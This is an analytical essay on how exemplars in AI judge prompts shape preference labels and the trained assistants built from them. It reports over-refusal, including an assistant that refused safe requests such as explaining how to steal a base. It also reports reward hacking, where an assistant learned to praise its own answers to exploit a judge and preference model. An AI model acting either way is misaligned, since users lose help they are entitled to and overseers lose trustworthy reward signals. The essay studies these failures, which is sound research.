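A researcher could separate the explanations by taking exemplars from one dataset and testing the judge on cases that other people had labelled under the same principle. A better understanding of harm should carry over to the new cases, but a habit learned from the first group of annotators should not. Under either explanation, the judge learned something about which answers win, so both count against the view that exemplars only fix the format. They differ on whose judgment the exemplars reflect. Exemplars that a researcher writes to interpret a principle reflect the researcher's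 judgment, while those taken from crowdsourced data reflect the crowdworkers', including habits that the constitution's writers may want to remove, as Anthropic did with evasiveness.

### When most of the exemplars accept

Ahmad and colleagues varied the proportion of each verdict in the exemplars and kept the answers being judged the same. The answers came from a small video model that was asked questions about short clips. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, never saw the clips and decided only whether each answer matched a reference answer. Two people labelled 200 answers from each of two datasets, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements. The table shows the results for different sets of four exemplars.

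| Exemplars that accept | NExT-QA: judge accepts | Wrong acceptances / rejections | MSVD-QA: judge accepts | Wrong acceptances / rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 33 / 30 | 64.0% | 31 / 30 |
| 2 of 4 (set S4) | 55.5% | 40 / 42 | 61.5% | 35 / 39 |
| 2 of 4 (set S5) | 55.0% | 33 / 36 | 66.0% | 32 / 27 |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 66 / 7 | 83.0% | 52 / 13 |
| *Human consensus* | *56.5%* | | *63.5%* | |

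With three accepting exemplars, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 points above the human rate on one dataset and 19.5 points above it on the other. With three rejecting exemplars, it was within 1.5 points of the human rate.

This asymmetry is odd because, if exemplars simply shifted the judge by a constant amount, a majority of rejections should lower the acceptance rate about as much as a majority of acceptances raises it. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge is already biased towards acceptance, so mostly accepting exemplars tip many borderline cases, while mostly rejecting ones only cancel the bias. But their own figures don't show this bias, since with balanced exemplars on NExT-QA the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did. The acceptance rate also had plenty of room to fall. The judge's probabilities would help to explain the result, but the researchers did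 not record them.

The large jump also depends on a single set of exemplars, which had two questions about the order of events where the other sets had two about causes. Ahmad and colleagues reply that the scores for different question types in the test are only about 9 points apart, too little to explain a jump of 20 to 30. This reply is not very convincing, because it concerns the questions the judge had to assess, while the set differed in its exemplar questions. Prompts with a single exemplar provide better support. Two sets whose exemplar was an acceptance had acceptance rates of 61.0% and 78.4% on the two datasets, compared with 55.9% and 71.0% for two sets whose exemplar was a rejection. One of the accepting sets had the usual mix of question types.

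With a single exemplar in the prompt, the share of NExT-QA answers that the judge accepted ranged from 53.1% to 71.2% across five draws, a spread of 18 points. Without exemplars, the share was 55.1%. Many studies report this share as the video model's accuracy, so a researcher who had tried only the most favourable draw would have reported a 16-point improvement. The average improvement over the five draws was 5.9 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. With four exemplars, the spread was 4.2 points, excluding the set with three acceptances.

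These ranges come from the full test set. The video model also received the exemplars, which could change the wording of its answers, so part of the 18 points may reflect different answers rather than different verdicts. The acceptance rates in the table don't have this problem, because they are based on 200 answers per dataset that were identical under every prompt.

The result applies most directly to judges that accept or reject a single answer, where there is no order to swap. A critique prompt is similar because the model either approves an answer or rewrites it. Two of Anthropic's five critique exemplars approve the answer, as does one of the four in LangChain's version. If critics respond to the share of approving exemplars as this judge did, the two prompts could lead to different approval rates, whatever the exemplars are about.

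### Stable agreement can hide many changed labels

The change in Ahmad and colleagues' judge barely shows in its rate of agreement with humans. The next table groups the 200 NExT-QA verdicts by the human decision, for the balanced set S5 and for the set with three acceptances.

| | Balanced exemplars (S5) | Three of four accept |
|---|---|---|
| People accept, judge accepts | 77 | 106 |
| People accept, judge rejects | 36 | 7 |
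| People reject, judge accepts | 33 | 66 |
| People reject, judge rejects | 54 | 21 |
| **Agreement with people** | **65.5%** | **63.5%** |

Agreement fell by only two points, but at least 62 of the 200 verdicts (31%) changed. The judge wrongly rejected 29 fewer answers and wrongly accepted 33 more. These are net figures, in which opposite changes cancel out, so the true number of changed verdicts could be higher.

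The arithmetic is the same for any judge with two possible verdicts. Let $g$ be the share of labels that change from wrong to right, taking the human label as right, and $l$ the share that change from right to wrong. Then

$$\text{change in agreement} = g - l, \qquad \text{share of labels changed} = g + l.$$

A study that reports only the net change in agreement with human preferences leaves the total share of changed labels almost unknown. For summaries, Lee and colleagues report 76.1% agreement without exemplars and 75.7% with two. The exemplars must have changed at least 0.4% of the labels. They could have changed as many as 48.2%, if every label that was wrong without exemplars (23.9%) became right and every label that was wrong with them (24.3%) had been right before. For harmlessness, the same calculation gives a range of 2.7% to 58.5%.

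Gains and losses can cancel for two reasons. First, when exemplars make a judge more lenient, as in the table, it corrects some wrong rejections but adds some wrong acceptances. Second, the labels most likely to change are those on which the judge is least reliable. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges matched the reference verdict on 60–69% of the pairs where swapping the order of the two answers made no difference, but on only 47–51% of those where it changed the verdict, so they were in effect guessing on the second group. If new exemplars mostly change verdicts on the same kind of borderline pair, about as many labels will become right as become wrong.

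In an early test, adding exemplars to a judge prompt probably changed many verdicts but left agreement with people about the same. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tested whether exemplars make a judge's choice less dependent on the order of the answers. Without exemplars, GPT-4 made the same choice in both orders for 65.0% of pairs, favoured whichever answer came first for 30.0%, and favoured whichever came second for 5.0%. With exemplars, the figures were 77.5%, 10.0% and 12.5%. The share of pairs where it favoured the first answer fell by 20 points, so GPT-4 changed its verdict in at least one order for at least a fifth of the pairs. In a separate measurement, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often with exemplars as without.

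The exemplars did not remove position bias from every judge. Without exemplars, GPT-3.5 favoured the first answer in 50.0% of pairs and the second in 1.2%. With them, it favoured the first in 16.2% and the second in 28.7%. Much of its bias had shifted from the first answer to the second.

Omar and colleagues' results also indirectly suggest that labels changed. A majority vote over three prompts (one without exemplars, one with exemplars and one that asked for reasoning) passed in 41.3% of combinations, more than any of the three alone. GPT-5.6 Luna passed on 53% of its datasets with the vote and on no more than 41% with a single prompt. If the three prompts had always produced the same labels, the vote would have passed exactly as often as each prompt alone. Neither Omar and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues report how many labels differed. Ahmad and colleagues don't either, but their error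 counts set a minimum.

### Telling the effect of exemplars from noise

A count of changed labels can overstate the effect of changing the exemplars, because many judges change their verdicts even when the prompt stays the same. In *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o grade answers to school maths problems from 1 to 10. Without exemplars, nearly half of its grades differed between two runs of the same prompt.

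Song and colleagues then added up to 128 exemplars, each a problem and an answer with a grade and a written reason. Two runs gave the same grade more often as the number of exemplars grew, even though the exemplars were drawn at random for each problem, so two runs almost never shared the same ones. With enough exemplars, it seems to matter less which ones are drawn. Exemplars without grades and reasons brought almost no improvement.

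GPT-4o had written the exemplars' grades and reasons itself in earlier runs without exemplars, so this greater consistency did not come from human judgment. The exemplars held the judge to its own typical grading. ALLURE, a method Li and colleagues mention, instead uses exemplars to correct the judge, repeatedly adding cases in which it had deviated significantly. Either approach could make a judge more consistent between runs, so consistency alone isn't evidence that the judge has learned a human standard.

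Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, worked out a way to subtract the noise. They studied the wording of the instruction and not exemplars, but the method would suit both. Each of 25 judges labelled an item under one instruction, then again under the same instruction, and also under a reworded one that asked for the same thing. The effect of the rewording is

$$\Delta = (\text{share of verdicts that survive rewording}) - (\text{share that survive repetition}).$$

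Kimi K3, for example, picked the same answer in 96.5% of pairwise comparisons when the researchers reworded the prompt, and in 99.2% when they repeated it unchanged. (The published $\Delta$ for this judge is −1.5 points rather than −2.7 because it uses only one order of the answers.) The averages over all judges with usable results were as follows.

| Task | Possible verdicts | Average effect of rewording |
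|---|---|---|
| Rate how well a summary holds together | 1 to 5 | −18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is factually correct | yes or no | −5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two responses | A or B | −4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | A or B | −3.4 points |

More than half of the effect on ratings came from the width of the scale. The effect shrank to −7.4 points when Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the five grades into "high" and "low". They had set 2 points as the smallest effect worth caring about. After they accounted for the tendency of models from the same company to behave alike, only the effects on ratings and on factual statements were clearly larger than 2 points.

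The method fails for judges that are very inconsistent to begin with, because their agreement is already low and can't fall much further. Their $\Delta$ can be close to zero even if they are sensitive to wording. The researchers therefore set aside results where fewer than 90% of verdicts stayed the same when repeated. They had also withdrawn an earlier version of the benchmark, partly because the correct answer always came first in its comparisons, so a judge that always answered "A" would have got a perfect score.

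*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a smaller study, found more changes. A second prompt with the same meaning reversed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, each with 20 trials per prompt. The cases came from only ten questions and two judges, and the second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so wording was not the only difference.

In *JudgeSense*, rewording lowered the agreement of a small judge, Llama-3-8B, by 11.4 points on yes-or-no questions about facts. Ahmad and colleagues also collected yes-or-no verdicts, from a newer Llama model of the same size, and their accept-heavy exemplars changed at least 31% of them. The tasks differ, but the proportion of accept and reject verdicts in the exemplars seems to have mattered considerably more than the phrasing of an instruction usually does. Replacing one balanced set with the other changed at least 13 of the 200 verdicts (6.5%), because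 the number of wrong acceptances differed by seven and the number of wrong rejections by six. The judge accepted almost the same share of answers with both sets.

For a constitutional judge, the corresponding experiment would label the same pairs with two sets of exemplars and repeat the labeling with one set to measure noise. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) measures how often a safety judge's verdict flips when the prompt adds a short explanation of terms likely to be unfamiliar to it, rather than different exemplars. The researchers expect more flips when the initial verdict is less certain. If the same is true of exemplars, an average over many clear-cut red-team prompts would understate their influence.

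Like agreement, a count of flipped verdicts misses any change in a soft label that doesn't cross 50%. It also treats a shift from 0.51 to 0.49 as a full reversal. The average change in log-odds is a better measure when the labels are used to train a preference model.

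## Whether the choice of exemplars survives into the trained model

The finished assistant works without the exemplars, so they can have a lasting influence only through the training data. That influence can be direct, through the revisions that the assistant learns to imitate, or indirect, through the judge's labels.

### Random and systematic label errors

A preference model looks for features that winning answers share. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, describe this as logistic regression, a standard method for predicting outcomes with two possible values. A language model turns answer $y$ to conversation $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x,y)$, and the score is a sum of these numbers with weights $\eta$. The predicted probability that A wins is

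$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\!\left(\eta^\top\left[\phi(x,y_A) - \phi(x,y_B)\right]\right)$$

The scores depend only on the difference between the two answers, so exemplars that made the judge equally more lenient toward both would leave the scores unchanged. A preference for cautious answers would change the scores, and the preference model can learn it.

Suppose first that the judge reverses a share $\varepsilon$ of its labels at random. A label of $p$ then becomes, on average,

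$$p' = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,p$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a label of 0.75 becomes 0.70, and the gap between the two scores falls from 1.1 to 0.85, but the better answer still scores higher.

Suppose that the exemplars add a constant $b$ to the log-odds of the more cautious answer. The regression can't distinguish this from a real advantage of cautious answers, so it gives caution an extra weight of $b$. More data makes the estimate of $b$ more precise but doesn't shrink $b$ itself. For evenly matched pairs that differ in caution, the standard error of the weight is about $2/\sqrt{n}$. With 182,831 such pairs it would be about 0.005, so the preference model could learn a bias as small as 0.02.

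An experiment by Lee and colleagues fits the claim that random errors mostly average out. They replaced their large judge with a much smaller one, which agreed with humans on 62.7% of summary comparisons, compared with 78.0% for the large one. When the two summaries were swapped, the small judge still chose the same position in 56% of pairs, nearly always the second. Averaging over the two orders removes most of this bias, so many of its errors had little to do with the summaries. A preference model trained on its labels agreed with people on 66.4% of new pairs, more often than the judge had, though on different test pairs.

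A 15-point loss in agreement had almost no effect on the trained model. Human evaluators preferred its summaries to a baseline model's 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the model trained with the large judge. Longer summaries tend to win such comparisons, and after correcting for length, both figures were 59%.

### What a shift of two per cent could do

Suppose that one set of exemplars changes the labels on 2% of Anthropic's 182,831 comparisons, or about 3,700 labels. One side would typically gain a surplus of only about 60 labels if the changes went in random directions, but about 3,700 if they all favoured the cautious answer.

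The effect on the preference model depends on which pairs these labels fall in. If every pair has a more cautious and a less cautious answer, and each used to win half the time, the more cautious answer now wins 52% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of $\ln(0.52/0.48) = 0.08$. But if only a tenth of the pairs differ in caution, the same labels raise the more cautious answer's share in those pairs from 50% to 70%, and the gap is 0.85. A small set of exemplars could therefore have little effect on average but a large effect on one kind of case.

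Reinforcement learning can then magnify the preference. It rewards high scores but penalises the assistant for moving away from its starting point $\pi_0$. If Lee and colleagues' version of this procedure ran until it reached its optimum, the probability of each answer would be

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right), \qquad \beta = 0.05$$

so the exponent is 19 times the score. Take two answers that start out equally likely and differ only by the gap of 0.08. The cautious one would end up with 82% of their combined probability, although it won only 52% of the labels.

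Real training stops well before this optimum. Lee and colleagues, for example, chose the stopping point by using an AI judge to compare a few versions of the model and reading a dozen examples. The helpfulness comparisons used to train Anthropic's preference model could also discourage excessive caution, which often makes an answer less helpful.

Anthropic's researchers saw preferences grow stronger when they trained their assistants for too long. The assistants became too harsh in reply to harmful prompts, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies. The cause could have been the principles, the exemplars or the judge's own tendencies. The researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage accusatory answers, which seemed to help.

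### What weakens the influence in Constitutional AI

Soft labels preserve the size of the exemplars' effect. If the exemplars raise the cautious answer's label from 0.50 to 0.52 in every evenly matched pair, the preference model learns to score that answer 0.08 higher in log-odds. Hard labels would exaggerate the effect wherever it moves a label across 50% and erase it everywhere else.

Drawing one of 16 principles for each comparison dilutes the peculiarities of any single principle. Anthropic's researchers found that this made the preference model noticeably more robust. It does much less about the exemplars. If $s_c$ is the judge's evidence for the cautious answer under principle $c$, the log-odds average roughly

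$$\frac{1}{16}\sum_{c=1}^{16}(s_c + b) = \bar{s} + b$$

and the push $b$ remains, because all the labels share the same exemplars. Some principles may leave less room for the exemplars than others, so $b$ need not be exactly constant. Drawing the exemplars from a larger pool would average out the quirks of particular cases, but it would not remove a preference that runs through the whole pool.

The researchers also limited the near-certain labels from the judge that reasons in writing, because assistants trained on them gave more extreme answers. Limiting the labels to 20–80% helped slightly and 40–60% helped more, so they used the narrower range.

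Clamping turns a label of 0.98 into 0.60, so the preference model has to learn a score gap of 0.41 instead of 3.9. It doesn't change which answer the label favors. If a change of exemplars reverses the judge's choice, the label still reverses, but it moves from 0.40 to 0.60 instead of from 0.02 to 0.98.

Clamping may give weak preferences more relative weight. Suppose all labels are 0.98 or 0.02 before clamping. A kind of answer that always wins has a score gap of 3.9, and one that wins 52% of the time has a gap of about 0.08. After clamping, the gaps are 0.41 and 0.016, so the strong preference has shrunk almost tenfold and the weak one only fivefold. If the developers then train for longer to make up for the smaller scores, they lose some of the protection that clamping provided.

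### Two models trained on different labels

In an appendix, Lee and colleagues describe a small test of whether changing the judge's prompt affects the finished model. They trained two models to summarise Reddit posts and changed only the prompt that produced the labels. For one they used the base prompt, and for the other the detailed prompt with reasoning.

| | Base prompt | Detailed prompt with reasoning |
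|---|---|---|
| Judge's agreement with people | 76.1% | 78.0% |
| Preference model's agreement with people | 77.9% | 74.2% |
| Evaluators prefer the trained model to the baseline | 63% | 67% |
| The same, corrected for length | 59% | 63% |
| Evaluators prefer this model to the other | 41% | 59% |
| The same, corrected for length | 45% | 55% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that small gains in agreement may noticeably improve the final model. They add that two models are too few for a general conclusion.

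Agreement with people probably doesn't fully explain the result. The small judge's agreement was 15 points lower, yet its model did almost as well against the baseline. Of the two preference models here, the one with lower agreement led to the summaries people liked more. A more likely explanation is that the two prompts favoured different kinds of summary and the trained models picked up the difference. Net agreement changed by only 1.9 points, but far more labels may have changed, some towards agreement and some away from it.

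The test suggests that the wording of a judge's prompt can affect the finished model. But neither prompt contained exemplars, and because each prompt was used in only one training run, some of the difference could be chance variation between runs.

### Following an exemplar through Self-Align

The direct route is easier to trace, because the exemplars' phrases can turn up in the trained model's answers. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) introduced the Self-Align method in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*. They wrote 16 principles and five exemplars, and used 195 seed prompts to have a base model, LLaMA-65b, generate several hundred thousand questions. The same model then answered each question with all the principles and exemplars in its prompt. In each exemplar, the assistant first notes which principles apply and then answers.

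After filtering, 258,878 answers remained, or about 50,000 for every exemplar. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on the questions and answers, leaving out the principles, exemplars and notes. They then had the resulting model write longer answers and fine-tuned the base model on those to produce the final model, Dromedary. Two rounds of fine-tuning therefore separate Dromedary from the exemplars.

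In the first exemplar, the user asks who the president of the United States is in 2025. The assistant replies that, as an AI language model, it has no knowledge after September 2021 and can't predict the answer. It continues with "However, I can give you the following information" and a numbered list, in which it names Joe Biden as president at that time and advises the user to check the latest information.

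This pattern is easy to recognise in the training data. One generated question asked for characters from the 2023 season of *Stranger Things*. The answer has the same opening and transition, and the model also copied the list, even though it had nothing to put in it. The first of the two items is that the assistant has no information about the 2023 season, and the second is a repeat of the advice to check the latest information.

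The pattern also survived in Dromedary, which answered without any exemplars. Sun and colleagues print eight of its replies to harmful, sensitive or nonsensical questions from earlier studies. Seven begin by saying what an AI language model cannot do, continue with "However, I can", and end in a numbered list. Some of the questions ask how to steal from a grocery store or get into someone else's online accounts, although none of the five exemplars involves a harmful request. Presumably the model learned to refuse from the written principle on ethics and took the form of its refusals from the exemplars about missing knowledge.

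So far this fits the view that exemplars teach format, but the format includes a decision to offer related facts when a direct answer isn't possible. That is sensible for a question about a future president. But when a user asked Dromedary whether one can trust Asians, it declined to give a definitive answer and then listed poll results on how Americans view Asians. Text-Davinci-003, an OpenAI model in the same comparison, replied that it is important to judge people by their own actions and not to make assumptions about a whole group.

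The opening phrase alone would be weak evidence, because Sun and colleagues also trained the model on 910 question-and-answer pairs about its identity. A grammatical error found in both an exemplar and the model's output is stronger evidence. In the weather exemplar, the assistant can "recommend you to" check a forecast, "or by watching the news". When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, Dromedary recommended that the user check the local library, "or by searching for meditation on the internet". The same error appears in a training answer about directions to a mall, which links the exemplar to the trained model.

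The exemplars' decisions survived training less well than their phrases. In one exemplar, the assistant responds to a question about the weather by explaining that it has no live weather data. In another, it asks for more details about Zhiqing Sun, the paper's first author, whom the base model did not know. Dromedary failed on nearly the same questions. It answered a question about the weather in New York with the city's population, and when asked who Zhiqing Sun is, it invented a professor in California born in 1966.

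Both wrong answers begin with "Here is what I know about", a phrase from a fifth exemplar in which the assistant recites facts about alpacas from Wikipedia. The model seems to have followed that exemplar's approach instead of the other two, even on the questions they were written for. A different fifth exemplar might have prevented this, but the researchers did not train a second model to find out. They suggest testing the effect of individual principles in future work and don't mention exemplars.

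### Exemplars and later reinforcement learning in SALMON

The same group's next model, Dromedary-2, also went through reinforcement learning. *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) counts six exemplars as the model's only human demonstrations, alongside 31 principles. The paper's comparison with other systems lists the model as using no human preference annotations. But its preference model trained on 160,000 human comparisons from Anthropic's public data before training on AI labels.

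For this version they rewrote the five exemplars and added a sixth, borrowed from the chatbot project FastChat. The sixth answers a request for birthday party ideas with a short introduction, eight numbered suggestions and a closing remark. With the new exemplars, the model performed better even without the separate step that had taught Dromedary to write longer answers. This is the closest published case of a change in exemplars followed by a change in the trained model. However, the researchers also switched to Llama-2, used different training questions and added a principle about languages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the exemplars.

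Some of the rewritten exemplars describe the assistant as "an AI language model developed by the Self-Align team". After fine-tuning, Dromedary-2 unnecessarily opened an answer about inflation and unemployment with the same words. After reinforcement learning, its answer to the same question no longer included them. When asked to speak like Elon Musk, the model gave a disclaimer before reinforcement learning and answered in character afterward. The numbered points remained in both answers. The principles for reinforcement learning called for natural, varied language and, in analytical tasks, a summary followed by key points, so this training may have removed the stock wording and reinforced the numbered format. These samples are suggestive at best because the researchers picked them to illustrate the difference.

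If that explanation is right, the judge's exemplars in Constitutional AI could have a more lasting effect than the critique and revision exemplars. Reinforcement learning can undo a habit the model learned in the supervised stage, but it rewards any preference that the judge's exemplars introduced into the labels.

SALMON also measures a weakness in both the judge, which was the fine-tuned model, and the preference model trained on the judge's labels. The researchers took pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data and added a sentence in which the assistant praises its own response, presumably to the worse answer. The figures are the shares of pairs in which each model chose the answer that people preferred.

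| | Original pairs | Pairs with self-praise |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, asked for the more helpful answer | 68.4% | 20.0% |
| Preference model before training on AI labels | 71.8% | 56.3% |
| Preference model after training on AI labels, with helpfulness principles | 72.1% | 17.3% |
| The same model, with principles against habits such as self-praise | 69.8% | 89.8% |

The self-praise nearly always misled the judge. After training on the judge's labels, the preference model made the same error, although its accuracy on the original pairs rose slightly. This consistent error appears to have carried over from the judge, whose ordinary mistakes did no visible harm. The format of the preference model's input also changed, which may account for part of its drop in accuracy on pairs with self-praise.

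In early reinforcement learning runs, the assistant started to praise its own answers. Once the researchers noticed the problem, a written instruction largely fixed it. This judge had no exemplars in the test, so they did not cause its weakness for self-praise, but a consistent preference that came from exemplars would reach the assistant in the same way.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have trained two models that differ only in their exemplars. Lee and colleagues trained one of the two models needed for such a comparison, a harmlessness assistant whose training labels came from a prompt with two exemplars. Evaluators rated 88% of its answers harmless, compared with 76% for an assistant trained on human labels. One exemplar, about embezzlement, rates a reply that dodges the question as less harmful than one that explains how to do it. Training another assistant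 on labels from the same prompt without exemplars would have shown whether the exemplars changed the assistant's behavior, for instance by making it more evasive.

A full experiment could use the two sets of exemplars described earlier, one in which the explained refusal always wins ($E$) and one in which the curt refusal always wins ($E'$). The principles, conversations and pairs of answers would stay the same. The researchers would compare the labels, the preference models' scores for new pairs of explained and curt refusals, and how often each finished assistant refuses curtly.

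They would also need to train several assistants with each set, because training runs differ by chance. As a second control, they could reverse randomly chosen labels in $E$, as many as differ between $E$ and $E'$, to separate the effect of the changes' direction from that of their number. If the assistant changes with $E'$ but not with the random reversals, the preference in the exemplars caused the change. On the format view, assistants trained with $E$ and $E'$ should differ no more than two assistants trained with $E$.

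With 2,000 test questions per assistant, the standard error of the difference between two refusal rates near 50% is about 1.6 points, so a five-point difference would be clear if repeated runs agreed. Comparing preference models is the natural place to start because it needs no reinforcement learning and would take much less compute. To test the first stage of training, researchers could replace Anthropic's critique exemplars with LangChain's and count how often the model rewrites a refusal that was already good enough.

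## Whether exemplars can be dropped, and where the human judgment then goes

The third view is that a capable model can apply a written principle without being shown examples. This has become more plausible as models have improved. Dropping exemplars also prevents a judge from picking up a bias from their order or learning from a careless ruling in one of them.

### The case for dropping exemplars

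Google took this approach a year after Constitutional AI. Its report on the first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), describes a recipe "loosely inspired from Constitutional AI". The developers used variants of Google's content policy as the constitution, relied on the model's "strong zero-shot reasoning abilities" to revise answers and choose between candidates, and then fine-tuned on the results. In Gemini Pro, the recipe mitigated most of the text harms that Google had identified, with no perceptible loss of helpfulness. This result is for the whole recipe, so it doesn't show what exemplars would have added. Policy experts and engineers still wrote some of the harmful queries, and the developers compared answers side by side to find out where the models needed more training.

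The original reason for critique exemplars, keeping the model in its role, has also weakened. In *Self-Directed Synthetic Dialogues and Revisions Technical Report*, Lambert, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) had open models hold conversations that ended in a breach of a principle, then had the last turn criticised and rewritten. GPT-4 wrote the critiques because the open models could not yet produce stable ones. During processing, the researchers lost 4,112 conversations from a Llama 2 model, about 15% of its revisions, to problems such as changing the label that marks the speaker, but only three from DBRX, a newer model.

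An instruction can sometimes replace an exemplar. Anthropic's critique requests were worded as if the answer had a fault, and two of its exemplars showed the model that it could approve an answer instead. Lambert and colleagues allowed for this with an instruction, asking the critic to confirm that there was a violation before the answer was rewritten. Unlike Anthropic's exemplars, that instruction doesn't show how good an answer has to be to pass.

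*Reflect* (2026) handles that threshold with a number. A model answers with the constitution in its prompt, then gives its answer a score $s_i$ for each principle. It criticises and revises the answer only if

$$\min_i s_i < \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that a person sets. One low score is therefore enough to trigger a revision, however good the others are. The prompts are the same for every constitution, so a user can change the principles without rewriting anything else. Fixed rulings would be a drawback here, because a verdict that suited the old principles might not suit the new ones. The number settles less than it seems to, however, because the model still decides what deserves a low score.

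Exemplars may even make results worse. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1* that few-shot prompts "consistently" hurt the performance of their model, which reasons at length before it answers. They advise users to describe the problem and the output format without giving examples. Their advice is about prompting the model in general, not about using it as a judge, but Lee and colleagues' much older judge also did slightly better on summaries and helpfulness without exemplars.

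In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave open models school and competition mathematics problems, with and without exemplars that contained worked solutions. The exemplars seemed to help at first because they led the models to write answers in a form the scoring program could read. The prompt told the models to put the final answer in a box, but the standard scoring program looked for the last number in the text, so it marked some correct answers wrong. Once the researchers corrected the program, strong models usually did as well or better without exemplars.

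Cheng and colleagues also replaced half of the text in the exemplars with "XXX". The largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, still did about as well as with intact exemplars, and sometimes slightly better. Exemplars with solutions written by stronger models helped more than traditional exemplars, but seldom beat a prompt with no exemplars. Only weak or old models, such as Llama-2-7B, clearly reasoned better with exemplars. This evidence suggests that exemplars mainly show a model the format, which a strong model can learn from an instruction instead.

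### Maths problems and star ratings

This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that large models learn reversed or meaningless labels from exemplars. The difference is probably due to the task. A maths problem determines its own answer, so a worked solution to another problem adds no information about that answer. A model that can already solve the problem does not need the exemplar.

Other tasks depend on a convention. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the same DeepSeek model's accuracy at sorting Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment rose from 76.8% without exemplars to 91.3% with 30. The model could presumably already tell a happy customer from an angry one. But the words of a review don't fully determine whether it belongs at level four or five, and the exemplars show where other people drew the line. So the advice against few-shot prompts does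 not hold for every task, even for the model it was written about.

Judging under a constitution involves both kinds of question. A strong judge can tell without an exemplar that instructions for building a bomb are harmful, but it can't work out from the word "harmful" whether a refusal should include an explanation, because that depends on what the developer wants. A defender of the third view would reply that the developer should write this preference down as a rule, which OpenAI has tried in detail.

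### A policy broken into yes-or-no questions

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, object that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves too much to the model's discretion. Their alternative, developed at OpenAI, starts from two written policies. The content policy sorts requests involving erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm into categories within each area. The behaviour policy assigns each category a type of response. The model should comply with a request to classify a hateful text, give a "hard" refusal to a request to write one, and give a "soft" refusal with an empathetic apology to a user who talks about suicide.

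The researchers then broke good and bad behaviour into 21 propositions that are true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". For each type of response, rules determine which combinations of propositions make an answer ideal, acceptable or unacceptable.

A language model called the grader checks the propositions. Its classification prompt contains descriptions of the policies and a few exemplars, and the grader answers "yes" or "no". The probability of "yes" becomes a number $\phi_i$, much as Constitutional AI uses the probabilities of A and B. So OpenAI kept exemplars in this method but gave the grader narrower questions.

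To tune these prompts, the researchers generated 518 answers with a model and labelled by hand which propositions were true of each one. They then repeatedly ran the grader on these answers, studied its mistakes and rewrote the prompts. The grader's average accuracy rose with model size, from 43.8% for the smallest model through 68.1% and 74.8% to 93.6% for the largest. The largest was right 99.6% of the time about threatening language but only 82.9% of the time about whether an answer fully complied with the request, which is harder to define. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers measured accuracy on the same answers they had used for tuning.

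In the last step, the grades become part of the reward for an answer $c$ to a prompt $p$:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

The first term comes from an ordinary preference model trained on helpfulness. The researchers chose the weights $w_i$ so that the total reward ranks answers in the order the policy requires. They needed no human comparisons, because they could prompt a model to write an ideal refusal, a judgmental refusal and a harmful answer, whose order the rules already set.

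Mu and colleagues compared this assistant with two others, one trained only for helpfulness and the other also trained on human comparisons about safety. Team members judged the answers without knowing which model had written them.

| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety comparisons | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
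| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The assistant trained on human comparisons was the safest but refused about one safe request in seven. In one printed example, it refused to explain how to steal a base in baseball.

An earlier version refused every safe request in the evaluation because its training data had too few refusals marked as bad answers. Only a third of the safe requests came with one, so good refusals outnumbered bad ones by three to one. The safety data caused this even though it made up just 1% of the comparisons. The researchers fixed the problem by adding bad refusals from a list of about 50. The verdicts were human labels on full comparisons, not exemplars, but they show that an imbalance in verdicts can persist through preference modelling and reinforcement learning.

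### Where the rulings went

Constitutional AI's published prompts contain eleven cases decided by hand. OpenAI's method has more detailed rules and also involved far more case-by-case human work. It has 518 labelled answers, each with several propositions to check, as well as the exemplars in the grader's prompts.

As a rough comparison, the researchers trained a mid-sized model on human preference data cut down to 518 answers. Its combined score on the automated evaluation was 81.5, compared with 94.1 for rule-based rewards. Different people labelled the data for the two methods, so the labels may differ in quality. Another plausible reason for the gap is that a preference model has to infer the boundary between safe and unsafe requests from examples, whereas the grader is given it in words and the labels only show where it misapplies the boundary.

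Most of the 518 labels involve little moral judgment. Whether an answer contains an apology is almost a matter of fact. The moral choices are in the rules for which features are desirable, and some of those rules are contestable. An ideal hard refusal must contain only a short apology and a brief statement that the assistant can't help. References to law or ethics count against it. When asked how to make a bomb, one assistant explained that its role is to provide useful and safe information. The paper classes this as a bad, "judgy" refusal and gives "My apologies, but I cannot help with that request" as the preferred response.

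Anthropic had made nearly the opposite choice by setting out to train an assistant that explains its objections. In the wifi case, OpenAI's rules would rank a curt refusal with an apology above an answer that explains the problem and suggests asking the neighbour. Both companies could defend their choice under the same principle about harm, but when a rule is written down, a reader can find the choice and disagree with it.

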